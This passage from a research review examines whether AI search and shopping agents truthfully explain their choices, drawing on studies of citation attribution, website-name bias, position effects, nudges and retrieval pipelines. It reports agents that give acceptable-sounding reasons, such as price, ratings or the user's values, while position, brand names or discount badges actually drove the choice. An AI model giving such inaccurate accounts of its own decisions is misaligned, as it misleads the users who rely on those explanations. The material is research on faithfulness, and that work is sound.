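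The design of the experiment may also have favoured the name-matching result. Patching can only detect differences between the two runs, and the name was one of the main differences because the irrelevant sentence was about something other than Uganda. A harder test would use a sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital, like the document about Berlin's nightlife. The researchers studied one small model, mostly with single-sentence documents and simple facts. They did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with the one that produces citations.

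### Tying citations to the text a model used

*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) divides citation methods into three families. The first trains models to write citations as they answer, and the second adds citations afterwards with a separate search or checking program. The third works out the sources from the model's computation, for example from its activations or what happens when parts of the input are missing. The third family is most directly concerned with which sources the model used.

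A simpler idea is to make the model quote its sources. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has the model follow each claim with a document number and a word-for-word extract. A reader can check such a citation quickly, but a model can choose its answer first and then find a quotation to fit. A document's position also seems to affect whether it is cited. On a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, the models cited only the first two documents 81.8% of the time.

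Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten measures, including one of their own, could distinguish between answers that came from the model's memory and answers based on the passages. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer based on the passages, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring how the answer's probability changed when passages were deleted scored about 0.6, perhaps because another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same fact. The best measures compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored 0.79. Even so, fewer than half of the answers that the researchers' own measure flagged as coming from memory did come from it. The measure mostly detected whether the model knew the number, rather than whether the answer came from that knowledge.

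Checking whether the passages support the answer scored 0.51, partly because the checking programs were weak. Abbas and colleagues say such checks are bound to fail, because a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but they had removed the original number from every passage in their experiment. No passage agreed with an answer from memory, and a competent checking program should have detected that.

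In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to report what their answers depended on. For each question, the model answered once with some outside information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, and four times without it. The information counted as influential if the first answer matched it and at most one of the other four did. It counted as non-influential if at least three of the four matched it anyway. The researchers then trained the model on its own responses, changing only a final line that names what the model relied on. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of this line, averaged over influential and non-influential cases, rose from 49%, which is no better than guessing, to 86%.

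After training, the models left out far fewer of the suggestions that had influenced them, and wrongly credited only a minority of those that had not. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of information that the training had not covered. But training a model on users' suggestions alone made its reports less accurate for other kinds of information. Even with the full training, Qwen3-8B got about one response in six wrong, mostly by confusing answers that agreed with the information and answers that depended on it.

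By this standard, if a model would have answered "Berlin" without document 1, it should report that it relied on no document, even when document 1 is in its input. That report is accurate, but it gives the reader no document to check. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system could then list "model memory" as a source. The system could still show document 1 next to the answer, labelled as support for the answer and not as its origin.

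## Do search agents say when a website's name swayed them?

A search agent is a language model that runs web searches for a user and decides which results to pass on. There is good evidence that websites' names influence that decision, but very little on whether agents mention this influence, although two research groups had their models write out reasons for every choice.

### Equally good items from different sites

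*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as search agents on 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or scholarly papers. For each request, the agent wrote a query, received up to ten live web results, wrote its reasoning and selected the results it thought met the request. It saw a title, a short extract and a web address for each result, but couldn't open the pages.

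An agent may select a site's items more often because they are better or sit higher in the list. To rule this out, the researchers had another model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing which site it came from. They compared items from different sites only if the items met exactly the same requirements. They also replayed every list in rotation, so a list of nine items ran nine times and each item occupied each position once. They could then compare, for example, how often the agent selected the Amazon item and the Walmart item when each was in third place.

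Some sites mostly face weak rivals, so a raw win rate would flatter them. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength while allowing for the opponents it met. Each site gets a rating β, with 0 for the average site, and a preference score of

(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2)),

where ν reflects how often the agent selected both items or neither. With β = 0.5 and ν = 3, for instance, the score is about 0.10, which means that the agent selects the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's equally good ones.

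Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. All 12 preferred Walmart and ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met a requirement that the other missed, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sites were swapped, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference about either site, it did so 19% of the time.

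The 68% probably overstates the harm to users. In shopping, the frequently retrieved sites that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A Pinterest post can match every stated requirement for a shirt without offering one for sale, so a shop's listing that misses one requirement may be the better choice.

The comparison also can't show that the name itself mattered, because items from different sites differ in other ways. So the researchers paired equally satisfying items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and removed the sites' names from the text. The agent had to pick one item from each pair, shown with the real web addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders. Agents picked the same item more often when it had the preferred address, by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, 9 to 21 for scholarly papers and 3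 to 24 for accommodation. Three of the accommodation results could be due to chance, but the preferred address increased selection in all 36 combinations of model and type of search. The address therefore affected the agents' choices.

### How a name can gain weight

A site's name may have been a useful clue during training. Among the sites that appeared most often, those whose items met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78. To test whether such an association could create a preference, Song and colleagues trained three small open models to choose the better product in 5,000 pairs labelled with invented site names such as Kelto and Varnis.

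When one name accompanied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later picked that name 70% to 75% of the time when choosing between two equally good products. When it accompanied the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they picked it 25% to 29% of the time. When the split was even, they picked it close to 50% of the time. This shows that training a model only on product quality can leave it with a preference for a name, though it doesn't show how commercial models came to favour Walmart.

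The training examples contained only the choice, with no reasoning, so a model can come to favour a name without having seen any reason to. If a user then asked why it had picked the Kelto product, it might have only the product's description and general ideas about good products to draw on. The researchers did not ask these models for explanations, so nobody knows whether they would have mentioned the name.

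### Reasons that do name the site

Agents sometimes give the website as a reason for their choice. Song and colleagues noticed this when a user had set a price limit and the listings gave no price. When one user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, the agent picked Walmart's listing over eBay's, reasoning that the shirt was more likely to be under $50 "due to typical Walmart pricing". When another user wanted a Safavieh rug for under $350, the agent picked Home Depot's listing over eBay's, partly because it thought Home Depot was more likely to provide a clear price. It also described the Home Depot rug as a Safavieh, although the listing printed in the paper doesn't mention that brand.

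Both explanations would count as successes in a mention rate, since they name the site as a reason for the choice. But the agent did not know what either shirt cost. It relied on an assumption about the shop instead, and a user who checked the listing would find nothing to confirm that assumption.

If the missing price fully explained the choice, adding the same acceptable price to both listings should remove the preference. The researchers tried this with five models. They also tried two instructions, one stating that the web address has no relation to the product's price, and the other stating that the less-favoured retailer usually has low prices. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the preferred site's product.

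| Model | No price shown | Same price added | Told address is unrelated to price | Told the rival is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, so assumptions about price probably contributed. For Tulu, they may explain most of the preference. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred site's product 93.6% of the time when both products cost the same, so "It is usually cheaper there" would explain at most a small part of its preference. Some of the remaining preference may come from the products themselves, because each product stayed with its own site in this experiment.

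The price experiment systematically measures agents' choices, but not their explanations. For explanations, the paper gives only the two examples above, without identifying the models that wrote them. These examples show that an agent can name the site, but we can't estimate from them how often agents do, and the paper doesn't report how often agents gave such reasons or mentioned the site at all.

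### Asking a model which sources it prefers

Instead of asking a model to explain each choice, a user could ask which sites it trusts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their choices. The researchers tested 12 models, most of them small, on news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. In the direct version, a model saw the names of two outlets and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect version, it saw two articles with equivalent content, each labelled with an outlet, and picked the one it would publish. The shopping version used the same product description for both shops.

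The researchers ranked the sources by the percentage of pairings each one won. The direct and indirect rankings agreed closely for some models and sets of sources and poorly for others. The direct preferences were also usually much stronger. A model that ranked the sources in a strict order and always followed it would produce percentages spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. For political news outlets, GPT-4.1-Mini's standard deviation was 29.0 when the researchers asked it directly and 18.1 when it chose between articles. Ministral-8B had an almost strict order of preference among online shops when asked directly (28.8), but the shop's name made practically no difference when the model chose between products (0.4).

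A name would be expected to matter more when a model has no other information, but a reversed preference is harder to explain. When GPT-4.1-Mini saw only the follower counts of news organisations' X accounts, it tended to rank those with fewer followers higher, but when it chose between articles labelled with follower counts, it favoured the higher counts. A user who relied on the preference it stated in the first case would have wrongly expected it to favour articles with lower counts.

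Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how common reversals are, using invented sources so that no real outlet's reputation could interfere. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, such as two different nationalities, and attributed each to a source, for example a newspaper and a private individual. The effect of the sources is

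P(first answer | sources shown) − P(first answer | no sources shown).

Researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 cases (15 contrasts for each of 13 models), the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it was significantly reversed. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B followed younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts between sources, but chose older people as more credible when asked.

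The models also agreed with one another more when asked directly which sources are credible than when choosing between conflicting facts (0.77 against 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings). The direct question may elicit a conventional view of credibility, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves by consulting shared theories about causes. But it also removes the conflicting facts, which could account for the difference in other ways.

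None of this measures whether models explain individual choices correctly. Even if a model's general statement "I trust Reuters more than Newsmax" is true, its explanation "I chose this article because Reuters published it" may be false, because the model might have chosen the article under any publisher's name. Conversely, GPT-4.1-Mini could wrongly say that it favours small accounts and then correctly report that it picked a particular article for its publisher's large following.

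### Telling a model to ignore the source

Khan and colleagues also used real news. For 3,855 events, each model chose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article and explained its choice. Hiding the outlets' names changed the mix of articles that most models picked, and swapping the names between articles changed it again. Telling the models not to be swayed by preconceptions about news sources and to focus solely on the quality of the article did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

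Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, had earlier found much the same for citations. Five models answered 1,340 questions about news events, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article to cite. The researchers measured the lean of the citations as

(left − right) / (left + right).

The lean toward left-leaning articles ranged from 5% to 11%. The upper figure is a modest difference, about 55 citations of left-leaning articles for every 45 of right-leaning ones. Removing the outlets' names reduced the lean, and swapping the names between the articles shifted citations toward the right-leaning ones by about as much again. Two instructions to avoid bias increased the lean in nearly every case. The study counted citations and did not examine reasons, but a reader who followed one of these citations would find a relevant article and no sign that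 the publisher's name had helped get it cited.

Instructions work for some purposes. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Getting a model to give more weight to a visible criterion seems easier than removing the influence of a name. This may be because the name affects the model's rating of the article's quality, so that an instruction to judge only on quality wouldn't remove that influence.

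### Testing the explanations directly

Neither Song and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues scored their models' explanations for mentions of the source, though both could have. Khan and colleagues required a brief explanation with every choice, and in their news study alone each model made more than 23,000 choices. However, each explanation came after the choice, and the prompt said that a good article should be "well-written, informative, and unbiased", so the models could give any of these three acceptable reasons without mentioning the publisher.

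Song and colleagues' experiment with swapped addresses is closer to the needed test because the agents reasoned before they chose. Llama-4-Maverick compared 289 pairs of products in two orders, for 578 comparisons between real and swapped addresses. A difference of 65 percentage points means that the model switched its choice to follow the preferred address in at least 370 of them. Researchers could read the reasoning in those cases and count how often the model cited the site as a reason for its choice. The effect is far larger than the 3 to 6 points typical of the hidden influences in the loan and hiring tests, so chance switches would distort the mention rate much less.

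The researchers would still need the usual controls, including repeating runs, counting mentions in the unchanged cases, and swapping addresses between two equally favoured sites. They would also need to categorise reasons such as "usually cheaper" separately and test them by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the choice changes.

Testing only an agent's reasoning would also miss the message that most users see. Song and colleagues' agents made a selection without writing a message to the user, so an experimenter would have to request one and score it separately. Judges shown invented labels for a text's date or origin seldom mentioned them, but agents may mention a shop's name more often, because people do give reasons like "it's from Walmart".

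## Do shopping agents name what drives their product choices?

Almost everything on a page, including the shop's name, can influence a shopping agent's choice. Some of these influences, such as a low price or a high rating, are sensible reasons to choose a product, while others, such as the product's place on the page, would sound odd as reasons. Researchers have measured both kinds in detail but have paid much less attention to the reasons agents give.

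### A mock shop

Researchers built ACES, a mock online shop, in 2025 to study what AI agents buy. Each page shows eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent sees a picture of the page, explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart. The user has stated no requirements, so the agent must choose something that would suit a typical person.

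Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also gave random products a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" tag (an endorsement from the shop) or a notice that only a few were left. Because the order was random, products in the top row were no better on average than those in the bottom row. If an agent picked from the top row more often, the position was the cause.

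To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model to between 3,700 and 4,000 choices by each agent. It gives every product on the page a score,

U = β₁(top row) + β₂(sponsored) + β₃(overall pick) + … + β₇ ln(price) + β₈(rating) + θ,

where each β is a revealed weight and θ stands for whatever else makes that product attractive. The probability that the agent picks product j depends on how its score compares with the others:

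P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

A β is easiest to read by converting it to e^β, which is the factor by which it multiplies the odds (the probability of being picked divided by the probability of not being picked). For Claude Sonnet 4, the β for the top row was 1.224, and e^1.224 is about 3.4. If a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance of being picked, its odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Moving it to the top row multiplies those odds by 3.4 to give 0.38, which is a probability of about 27%, or 2.7 times the original probability.

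The table shows the main weights as odds multipliers. A value above 1 means the change makes the agent more likely to pick the product.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Far-left column instead of far-right | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
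| Rating 0.1 higher | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Price 10% lower | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

All three agents favoured products that were cheaper, better rated or endorsed by the shop, and were slightly less likely to choose sponsored ones. The effect of position varied. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, which the other two tended to avoid, and being in the top row helped a product far more with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 than with Gemini. Moving a product up a row offset a price increase of 113% for Claude, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini.

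The effect might have come from how these models read pictures, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a plain text list. Being first instead of last multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 7.5 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-4.1, while for Gemini the odds were highest in third place.

These models are now more than a year old. The team has since run the shop with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and its latest summary still describes position biases as strong and as varying between providers and model versions. Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that the fifth hotel on the list was recommended only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first on average. Most models hardly responded to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found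 position effects on the final choice mainly when models were set to a lower reasoning effort. Whether position influenced a given recommendation therefore depends heavily on the model and its settings, which a shopper may not know.

### Telling an agent to ignore position

In September 2025, the ACES team added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position, but most of the bias remained in all three models. The multiplier for the top row fell from 3.5 to 2.8 for Claude, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini. The researchers call Claude's change statistically insignificant, but it is more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably had a small effect.

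Adding that the user was price sensitive changed the choices far more. For Claude, a 10% lower price multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.8 instead of 1.2, and the "Overall Pick" tag stopped affecting the choice. Khan and colleagues saw a similar contrast between instructions about sellers' prices and instructions about publishers' names.

The instruction to ignore position also listed what the agent should consider instead: the description, price, ratings, reviews and perhaps tags. An agent that cited the rating to explain its choice would appear to have complied, even if position had influenced it.

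### The reasons the mock shop collected

Before the agent chose a product, the ACES prompt required it to state its main criteria, say why it had prioritised them, assess each product against them and explain what made its choice superior. In the text-only version, the agent gave its choice first and a brief reason last, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The researchers did not compare the agent's stated criteria with the effects they measured.

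The researchers did read the explanations agents gave for some obvious mistakes. In separate tests, the eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated. When one listing had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In some explanations, the agent treated all eight listings as the same. In others, it identified the best one and then chose another without saying why. In a third group, it gave a reason for rejecting the best listing, such as that the lower price might be a display error or that it preferred the "standard" price.

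Those reasons might be real. But if an agent rejects a listing out of distrust of its unusually low price, it still has seven identical listings to choose from, and that distrust can't explain why it chose the second one rather than the sixth. Position is the most obvious possible cause, but none of the kinds of explanation the researchers describe mentions it.

For a proper comparison, an experimenter would take a page on which the agent had picked a product from the top row, swap that product with the one directly below it, change nothing else, and run both pages many times. Where the swap changed the choice, the experimenter would check whether the explanation had named position as a reason. Given the weights, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick from the top row 77% of the time (3.4/4.4) if all eight products were equally attractive. Without a row effect it would do so half the time, so the row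 must decide at least 27 choices in every 100. If the explanations named position in only one case out of 100, they would leave it out for nearly all of those choices. The row would decide fewer choices among real products, because some are good enough to be picked from either row.

Researchers could also use the same data to run Freedman and Toni's check of whether the criterion an agent called its main one contributed most to its choice.

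### Prices, ratings and nudges

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, looked at agents' reasoning alongside their choices. They tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 in more than 80,000 trials. The agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. Before each action, it wrote its thoughts and some notes to itself.

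The researchers' software could alter a page before the agent saw it. In two thirds of the main trials, it added a line of text to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. Behavioural scientists call such additions nudges, because they steer a choice without removing options. In further experiments, the researchers used pairs of products with equal ratings, and then made the prices equal too. The table shows how much each factor changed a product's chance of being picked, in percentage points.

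| Chooser | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Viewed first | Viewed first, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 | −15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | not tested |

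Most models relied heavily on ratings. When the ratings were equal, many relied on price instead. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product, for instance, rose from 30 points to 93. Thirty people who chose between the same pairs responded much less to every factor, and only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on them.

The order of viewing had a significant effect on only four of the 17 models in ordinary pairs, but on 13 when the products had equal ratings and prices. Of those 13, 12 favoured the product they had viewed second, a bias similar to that of the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. Order may act as a tie-breaker for most of these models. That would do the user little harm, but "It has better features" would still be a false explanation of a choice decided by viewing order.

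GPT-4.1 Nano's effect of 88.8 points means that it chose the first product it viewed about 94% of the time, almost regardless of rating or price. An explanation that gave rating or price as the deciding factor would therefore usually be wrong.

### What the agents' reasoning mentioned

Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' thoughts and notes. For each choice, GPT-4o recorded whether the agent mentioned price, rating (including the number of reviews), the nudge or anything else, and judged which of these had decided the choice. It had to support that judgement with a quotation, and it could not call a factor decisive if the two products were equal on it.

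The researchers conclude that the mentions "align well" with the measured effects, but they give no statistic for the agreement and call the analysis preliminary. The choices suggested that agents look first at ratings, then at price, then at nudges, but the researchers found this order hard to see in the reasoning. The broad agreement still counts in the agents' favour, because agents that named price and rating were naming factors that had large effects on most models.

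The mentions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the task told the agents to visit both tabs and record all the information they might need. In one example from the paper, an agent looking at a headset noted its price, its 70% rating from two reviews and that it could not be returned, which was one of the nudges. The agent hadn't yet seen the other product, so it couldn't have been giving reasons for choosing between the two. GPT-4o's judgements about deciding factors partly avoid this problem, but they rely on the agent's own account of its decision, which may not be accurate.

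The analysis had no category for position. If an agent said it chose the second product because it saw that one last, the explanation would have counted as "other", along with remarks about battery life or colour. GPT-4o put many cases under "other", which the researchers think may mean it misread some of the text. The analysis therefore supports a claim about price and rating, and to some extent about nudges, but it doesn't show whether the agents ever mentioned position.

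Explanations can also match choices on average but be wrong about particular choices, as Pawar and colleagues found when models matched clients with financial advisors. Cherep and colleagues' trials could help check for this, because each pair of products appeared with and without a nudge. A researcher could find the pairs in which adding the nudge changed the choice and count how many explanations called the nudge decisive.

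### How much a sales line is worth

An explanation that mentions a sales line also doesn't show how much the line affected the choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this effect in money. They showed models two closely matched products, added a line such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures the line's value to the seller.

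When prices were equal, shopping agents chose the product with added text at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of text. The price increase that cancelled this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the kind of text. "It was recommended by experts" could therefore describe a tie-breaker or something the agent would pay about a fifth more for, and the user couldn't tell which unless the explanation included how much the recommendation mattered.

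One of the most valuable additions described one product with the words "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These mean the same thing, so the model got no new information to help it choose. An agent could explain that it chose the first product because most buyers keep it. That might well be why the agent chose it, but most buyers also keep the product it rejected. Buecheler and colleagues let their models answer only "Left" or "Right", so there are no explanations to check for this.

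Longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect shopping agents from nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that a social-influence nudge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 37, and preselecting the product multiplied them by about 9. A higher reasoning setting appeared to strengthen one effect and weaken the other.

### Acting on a user's values

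In the experiments described so far, the agent mostly had to guess what the user wanted. Cherep and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the user's preferences. When the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect, and when it said that the user valued them highly, the agents followed the nudge almost every time. If an agent then gave the stated preference as its reason, its choices would largely be consistent with that explanation.

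Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave agents 14 everyday tasks, such as buying milk or booking a hotel, on copies of sites including Amazon and Airbnb. The instructions could include a concrete preference, such as vegan food, or a value, such as tradition or care for people and nature. Values are vaguer, so agents have more room to interpret them. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. For the 427 runs that reached the final page, the researchers compared what each agent wrote about the user's values with what it then did.

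The values often affected the agents' choices. Agents told that the user valued tradition looked for family-owned cafés, and those told that the user cared about nature tended towards organic products. But agents tended to stop at the first item they could connect to the value, however loosely. In one example, the agent reasoned that organic milk is innovative.

The researchers call a run a "rationalization" when the agent invoked the user's value but then followed a generic cue. For instance, an agent might acknowledge the user's concern for people and nature and then click on a discount. They report that discount and best-seller badges frequently overrode the user's values in this way. Agents also explored less when badges were present. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it averaged 2.6 steps in tasks with badges and 5.9 in tasks without them.

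The evidence that the badges caused this is weaker than in the shopping experiments. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so the comparison is mostly between different tasks, some of which need fewer steps anyway. The researchers adjusted for the type of task, but they did not run the same page with and without its badges.

Without a test, it is hard to recognise a rationalization when a discount badge and the user's values favour the same product. One agent, shopping for a user who valued frugality, rated headphones reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 a good option because of the discount and the features. Frugality may have driven that judgement, or the badge may have driven it, with frugality as the explanation. An experimenter could remove the badge and the old price, leave the headphones at $89.99, and see whether the agent still rated them a good option.

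## What can a model explain when another component made the selection?

A shopping agent explains its own choices, but in other products the language model that explains a selection made only part of it, or none of it. An AI search product runs a question through several components before a model writes the answer. A recommender can rank films or groceries with one system and use a language model to tell the customer why an item is on the list.

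### From the question to the citation

Suppose someone asks an AI search product which home internet provider is most reliable, and the answer cites a page from a review site. Products differ and companies publish few details, but an answer like this usually goes through the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the answering model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A model turns the question into search queries | The queries, if it wrote them itself |
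| Retrieval | A search component looks for matching pages | The pages that come back, but not the ones the search missed |
| Ranking | The search component orders the pages and drops the lowest | The order at most, but not how the component worked it out |
| Reading | The model receives extracts or opens some of the pages | The text it receives |
| Citing | The model writes the answer and attaches a few sources | The same text, plus its answer so far |

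The answering model chooses only from the pages that the search component returns. If the user asks "Why did you choose this source?", the model can at best describe how the page compares with the others it received. It can't explain why the search component returned that page or missed a better one. If the user asks why it ignored a review that the search never returned, the correct answer is that the review wasn't among the results, but the model could just as easily write that the review looked out of date.

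Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, splits the chance of a citation into two parts:

P(page cited) = P(page reaches the model) × P(model cites it, given that it reaches the model).

Suppose a search component passes page A to the model in 90% of runs and page B in only 10%. When the model receives A, it cites it 20% of the time, and when it receives B, it cites it 80% of the time. A will then appear in 18% of answers and B in 8%. Users will see A more often because of the search component, even though the model is four times as likely to cite B when it receives it. The model could not reveal this by describing A's merits.

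Tannenbaum, whose company monitors AI citations, also compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 15 commercial questions on one day in June 2026. When two products' answers to the same question were compared, they had no cited page in common 85% of the time. The sample is tiny and can't show which stage caused the differences. But if all four products said they had cited the best pages available, at least some of those explanations would be hard to believe.

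### What predicts a citation

While ChatGPT answers a question, OpenAI's servers send the user's browser a stream of data that usually includes the search queries and the pages found. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected these streams for 80 real users' questions, half in Chinese and half in English. They ran each question 20 times each on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and collected smaller samples from two other versions.

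In the runs where the queries were visible, neither Instant version ever searched for the user's exact question. In about two thirds of the runs with Chinese questions, they searched only in English. If a Chinese reader gets English sources, the reason is probably those queries rather than the quality of the pages.

GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main pages per run and cited six or seven, counting supporting pages that the user may not see listed. Over 20 runs of the same question, it retrieved 132 different pages on average, and 44.5% of them appeared in only one run.

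The best single predictor of a citation was how often the same page appeared in the other 19 runs. This measure distinguished a cited page from an uncited one for the same question 65% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 62% for GPT-5.3, compared with 50% for guessing. Extract length did nearly as well (62.5% and 61%), followed by the page's position in the results (62% and 56%). Publication date hardly helped.

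These are all modest correlations. A page that fits many wordings of a question will tend both to come up often and to be worth citing, so coming up often may not cause the citation. Still, the measure exists only across runs, so a model answering one question once has no access to it and couldn't mention it.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, worked on a larger scale with smaller models. They sent 651 questions about American home internet and 55 about business software to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days through the companies' APIs, collecting 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. They compared pages within the same website, because a popular site gets more citations whatever its pages look like. For example, pages with an FAQ section received 18% more citations across websites, but the section made no significant difference within a website.

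The page features reliably associated with citations measured how well a page matched the questions. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question received 15.5% more citations, and pages whose title was one standard deviation closer received 14.1% more. Length, headings and a named author had no reliable association with citations. If a model said it cited a page because the page was detailed and had a named author, those reasons would be respectable but would do little to explain why that page gets cited more than others.

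Chen and Koudas reran the home internet questions 13 times and recorded which pages ChatGPT's search returned. Every page ChatGPT cited was among them. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. How often a page came up in these searches, and how often it was in the top five, explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website. All the page features together explained 2.8%.

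That comparison somewhat overstates the importance of retrieval. ChatGPT can't cite a page its search didn't return, so retrieval and citation were bound to be related. The researchers also measured how well a page matched the whole set of questions, not the queries ChatGPT wrote. And content affects which pages the search returns. In the smaller business software market, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that much of the selection happens before the model starts comparing pages, but they don't show that content is unimportant.

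ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Either the ranking is good at identifying useful pages or the model tends to cite whatever is listed first, and observing more citations wouldn't show which is true.

### Experiments on the last stage

Chen and Koudas gave the models a fixed set of eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it 57% to 59% of the time in every position. Position therefore partly determines which sources ChatGPT's model cites. The search engine's original ranking still predicted citations after the rotation, so the ranking also carries some information about which pages are useful.

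In another experiment, the models ranked five products from short factual profiles, with brand names shown or hidden. When its name was shown, the cable company Spectrum was 33 percentage points less likely to make ChatGPT's top three. The researchers then assigned names at random and told the model that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Publishers' names had much less effect on these rankings.

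Source order and brand names affect the part of the process the model has access to, so it could in principle report them. The studies measured citations and rankings, not explanations, so we can't tell from them whether it would.

What a model knows from training may also affect the first stage. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when it would recommend that brand from memory, and 11% of the time when it wouldn't. The link may not be causal, because well-known brands differ in other ways too. But it suggests a truthful and useful explanation that a model could give: "I found this provider's page because I searched for the provider by name, although you hadn't mentioned it."

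### Pages visited but not cited

A list of citations also leaves out the other pages that the model could have cited. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers that 11 search models gave to real users in March and April 2025. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the model's search log.

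| Models | Pages visited (median) | Pages cited (median) | Answers without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

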